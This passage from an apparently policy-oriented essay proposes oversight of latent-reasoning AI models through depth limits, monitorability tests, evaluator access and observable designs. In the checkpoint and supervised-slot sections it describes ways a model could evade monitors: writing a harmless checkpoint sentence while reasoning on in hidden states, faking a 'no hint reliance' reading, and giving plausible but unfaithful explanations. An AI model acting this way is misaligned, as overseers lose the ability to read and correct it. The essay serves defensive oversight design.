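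The baseline matters just as much. The word "further" suggests that OpenAI will measure declines from Astra, which had already declined from Sol. If OpenAI instead compares each new model with the one before, five successive drops of four points would each stay within a five-point limit but add up to 20 points. A fixed baseline prevents this. The commitment also doesn't specify who decides that the limit has been reached, whether OpenAI would then stop training or only withhold the model, or what evidence about unfamiliar situations would lift the restriction.

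OpenAI has since proposed shared rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a series of thresholds at which developers would have to show adequate safeguards, with monitorability as the first check. It says OpenAI specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass.

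Perplexity would help decide when a model reaches a threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal to use it for comparisons between developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Perplexity suits thresholds fairly well because it tracks what models can do without writing out their reasoning, but developers would have to measure it on the same text and in the same units. A perplexity threshold may also trigger too late for looped models, if looping is why Astra is so far above the trend for its perplexity. A second threshold based on depth would help.

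The check could also come earlier than release. OpenAI already required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, as its safety overview describes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. The company treats a full safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it has yet to reach.

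Monitorability tests can also apply to latent reasoners because, according to OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, they work whatever the monitor reads, including actions and activations. Comparing scores on these tests could be a way to check the Forum's condition of "similar levels of insight". In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, SIM-CoT's hidden states would have come close to written steps on grade-school math by that standard, but would have failed on unfamiliar social questions. A test used for approval therefore has to include tasks the probe wasn't trained on.

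### Access for outside evaluators

Companies that test their own models have reasons to choose easy tests and to stop when the results look good. Under Redwood Research's proposal, outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. They would do this about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new design made a model much deeper.

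Testers would need more access to a model than ordinary customers get, because some of the proposed stress tests involve training the model to see whether it can reason or act without leaving evidence in its text. In another kind of test, researchers plant a known fault in a model and ask auditors to find it. A full answer would describe the unwanted behaviour, the motive behind it, the situations that set it off and the training that caused it. If auditors could find and explain faults equally well in a looped and an unlooped model, that would be better evidence than similar scores on a narrow test.

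Evaluators need enough time to test a model as much as they need permission. The system card for Astra reports that AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when the model acts as an agent, and that limited time reduced the depth of its analysis. A rule on access could set a minimum testing period that starts when the evaluators receive a working model.

An auditor hired by a company depends on that company for its fees and instructions. If the instructions don't mention architecture or monitorability, the auditor could do everything required without asking how many loops a model runs.

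OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that test models before release and help with independent assessments. Pachocki wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce mandatory safety standards. Either proposal would give evaluators some independence from the company under review.

### Three positions on latent architectures

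People who want developers to avoid opaque recurrence altogether worry most about what it could lead to. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. The number of weights doesn't limit how long a loop can run, because running a block 20 times needs no more weights than running it twice. A complete ban would also be easier to explain and enforce than a limit that companies could negotiate upwards.

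But a ban on loops wouldn't limit depth. The imaginary 40-layer model that runs its middle 20 layers four times is exactly as deep as an ordinary 100-layer model of the same width, yet only the looped model would break the rule. A ban on all latent reasoning would rule out every current model, because all transformers do some latent reasoning in each forward pass.

A limit on measured depth treats those two models alike. It lets developers use a few loops where these save memory or money, and it rules out a model with thousands of continuous thoughts before anyone trains it. The limit is hard to choose because nobody has shown at what depth monitoring stops working. A cautious regulator could set it near the depth of models that people already have experience monitoring, and raise it only when tests of deeper models support doing so.

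The case for accepting latent reasoning depends on the premise that written reasoning will become unreadable anyway. The same weights produce a model's chain of thought and its final answers, so training that makes the answers look good can also change how the model writes its reasoning. Continuous thoughts look less like answers, so this training might affect them less. If a model encodes a whole thought in one vector, an overseer might be able to interpret that vector on its own, which could be easier than decoding a private language spread over hundreds of tokens.

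This is possible, but there is little evidence for it at scale. The weights that produce a model's answers also produce its continuous thoughts, so training on answers still affects latent reasoning. A single vector might also mix several ideas. Coconut and CODI are partly readable, but probably because they learned from written solutions, and researchers have found readable values in thoughts that a model hardly uses. A law requiring a model that reasons in hidden states to explain its decisions would not be enough, because the model could learn to give plausible explanations that have little to do with its reasoning.

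Developers can keep their models reasoning in text and still benefit from better tools for reading hidden states. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, ahead of automated reviewers and human responders, and Pachocki sees great value in combining ideas from both kinds of monitoring. For now, a depth limit combined with monitorability tests looks like the best of the three choices. Much of the assurance has to come from the tests, since a model within the limit can still be hard to monitor.

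### Designs that build in observability

Developers may be able to keep some of the efficiency of latent reasoning and still give overseers something to read. Korbak and colleagues list such hybrid designs as an open research question. One option is a written checkpoint, where the model must put its intermediate results into words before it continues in hidden states. If the imaginary 40-layer model took 60 continuous thoughts in a row, its unwritten path would be 60 × 3,280 = 196,800 levels long. A checkpoint after every six thoughts would cut the longest unwritten stretch to 19,680 levels.

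This works only if nothing except text gets past the checkpoint. In a transformer, attention lets later positions read stored data from earlier ones, including those that held continuous thoughts. The model could write a harmless sentence at the checkpoint and continue reasoning from the earlier hidden states, so the developer has to block later positions from attending to the earlier thoughts. The text is then the whole state at each checkpoint, as in the word-feedback models that Liu and colleagues proved reconstructible, and an overseer with the text has everything the next stretch of reasoning can use.

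The drawback is that the model loses any result it didn't write down and may have to work it out again. The text can also be complete and still hard to understand. An overseer could check for this by giving the checkpoint to a different model and seeing whether that model can continue the solution. In John's reading problem, it could continue from "1200 pages, 20 a day" but not from "now the next step".

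The other option is to supervise a hidden state so that a monitor can read it. SIM-CoT does this for solution steps. A developer could also reserve one latent slot z for a property r that overseers care about, such as whether a hint changed the answer, and add a term to the training loss:

loss = task loss − λ · log p(r | z)

Here p is the probability that a fixed reader of the slot assigns to the correct label, and λ sets the weight given to that reading. The labels would come from runs with and without the hint. In control terms, the developer adds a sensor while building the system, so overseers don't have to search for the right combination of thousands of numbers afterwards.

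Training has to reward correct readings of the slot, whether they are yes or no. If it rewarded readings of "no reliance on the hint", the model could learn to produce that reading while still following hints. A supervised slot can also fail on unfamiliar tasks, as SIM-CoT's decoder did on common-sense questions. And the model may fill the slot correctly without using it, so the reading can serve as a warning but may not explain how the model reached its answer.

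### A developer that wants to double its recurrence

Suppose a developer's 40-layer model runs its middle 20 layers twice, and the developer wants to run them four times. The model now runs 60 layers per word and would run 100. At 82 levels per layer, its depth would rise from 4,920 to 8,200, so doubling the number of loops would make the model two-thirds deeper. The developer could publish this as a rise from about two and a half times the depth of Gemma 3 1B to about four times, without revealing the number of layers or loops, and an auditor would confirm the count.

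Suppose also that the developer's published policy requires a full monitorability test whenever depth rises by more than half. Before training the large model, the developer trains two small ones, one with two loops and one with four, until they reach the same perplexity. It then compares what they can do without writing out their reasoning. If the four-loop model is far ahead, the extra loops favour unwritten reasoning, and the developer learns this while the design is still easy to change.

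The full-size model then has to pass a test with a fixed limit. Say the monitor catches 80% of known bad cases on the two-loop model, and the policy allows a drop of less than ten points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about this many bad cases for each model:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

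Detecting a drop in the monitor's catch rate from 80% to 70% takes about 290 cases per model. With only 50, the test would miss such a drop about four times in five, so a rule that requires only "no significant decline" rewards developers for testing too little. The policy should instead require the developer to show that the drop is smaller than ten points. If the monitor catches 80% on the old model and 78% on the new one, with 290 cases each, the upper 95% confidence limit for the drop is about 7.6 points, and the new model passes. The developer would apply the same method to false alarms, so that it couldn't pass by making the monitor flag more cases overall.

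| Result | What the developer reports | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten capability on trend, drop shown to be under ten points | Depth, scores and methods in the system card | Releases the model after recalibrating and retesting its probes |
| Unwritten capability well above trend, monitors still effective | The gap from the trend as well | Limits the release while outside evaluators run stress tests, and adds no more loops |
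| Text monitors fail, monitors with hidden states pass | Both scores separately, with the tasks used to test the probes | Limits use to those kinds of task, or goes back to fewer loops |
| Both kinds of monitor fail | The failure, even if the model stays unreleased | Returns to two loops or adds written checkpoints, then tests again |
| Too few cases to decide | An inconclusive result | Collects more cases before any release |

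The third result would be the hardest to act on, because the developer would rely on a probe whose measured error rates may not hold for new tasks or after further training. As a compromise, the developer could run the block three times, for a depth of 6,560, and repeat the tests. It may not need to train a new model if it varied the number of loops during training, as Geiping and colleagues did with Huginn. It could also use fewer loops for sensitive work and four for routine tasks, provided it tests and reports each setting separately.

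A developer that goes back to fewer loops gives up performance that a competitor may choose to pursue. According to the summary of *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI similarly argues for shared rules because a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and common rules would let each company know what its rivals have to do.
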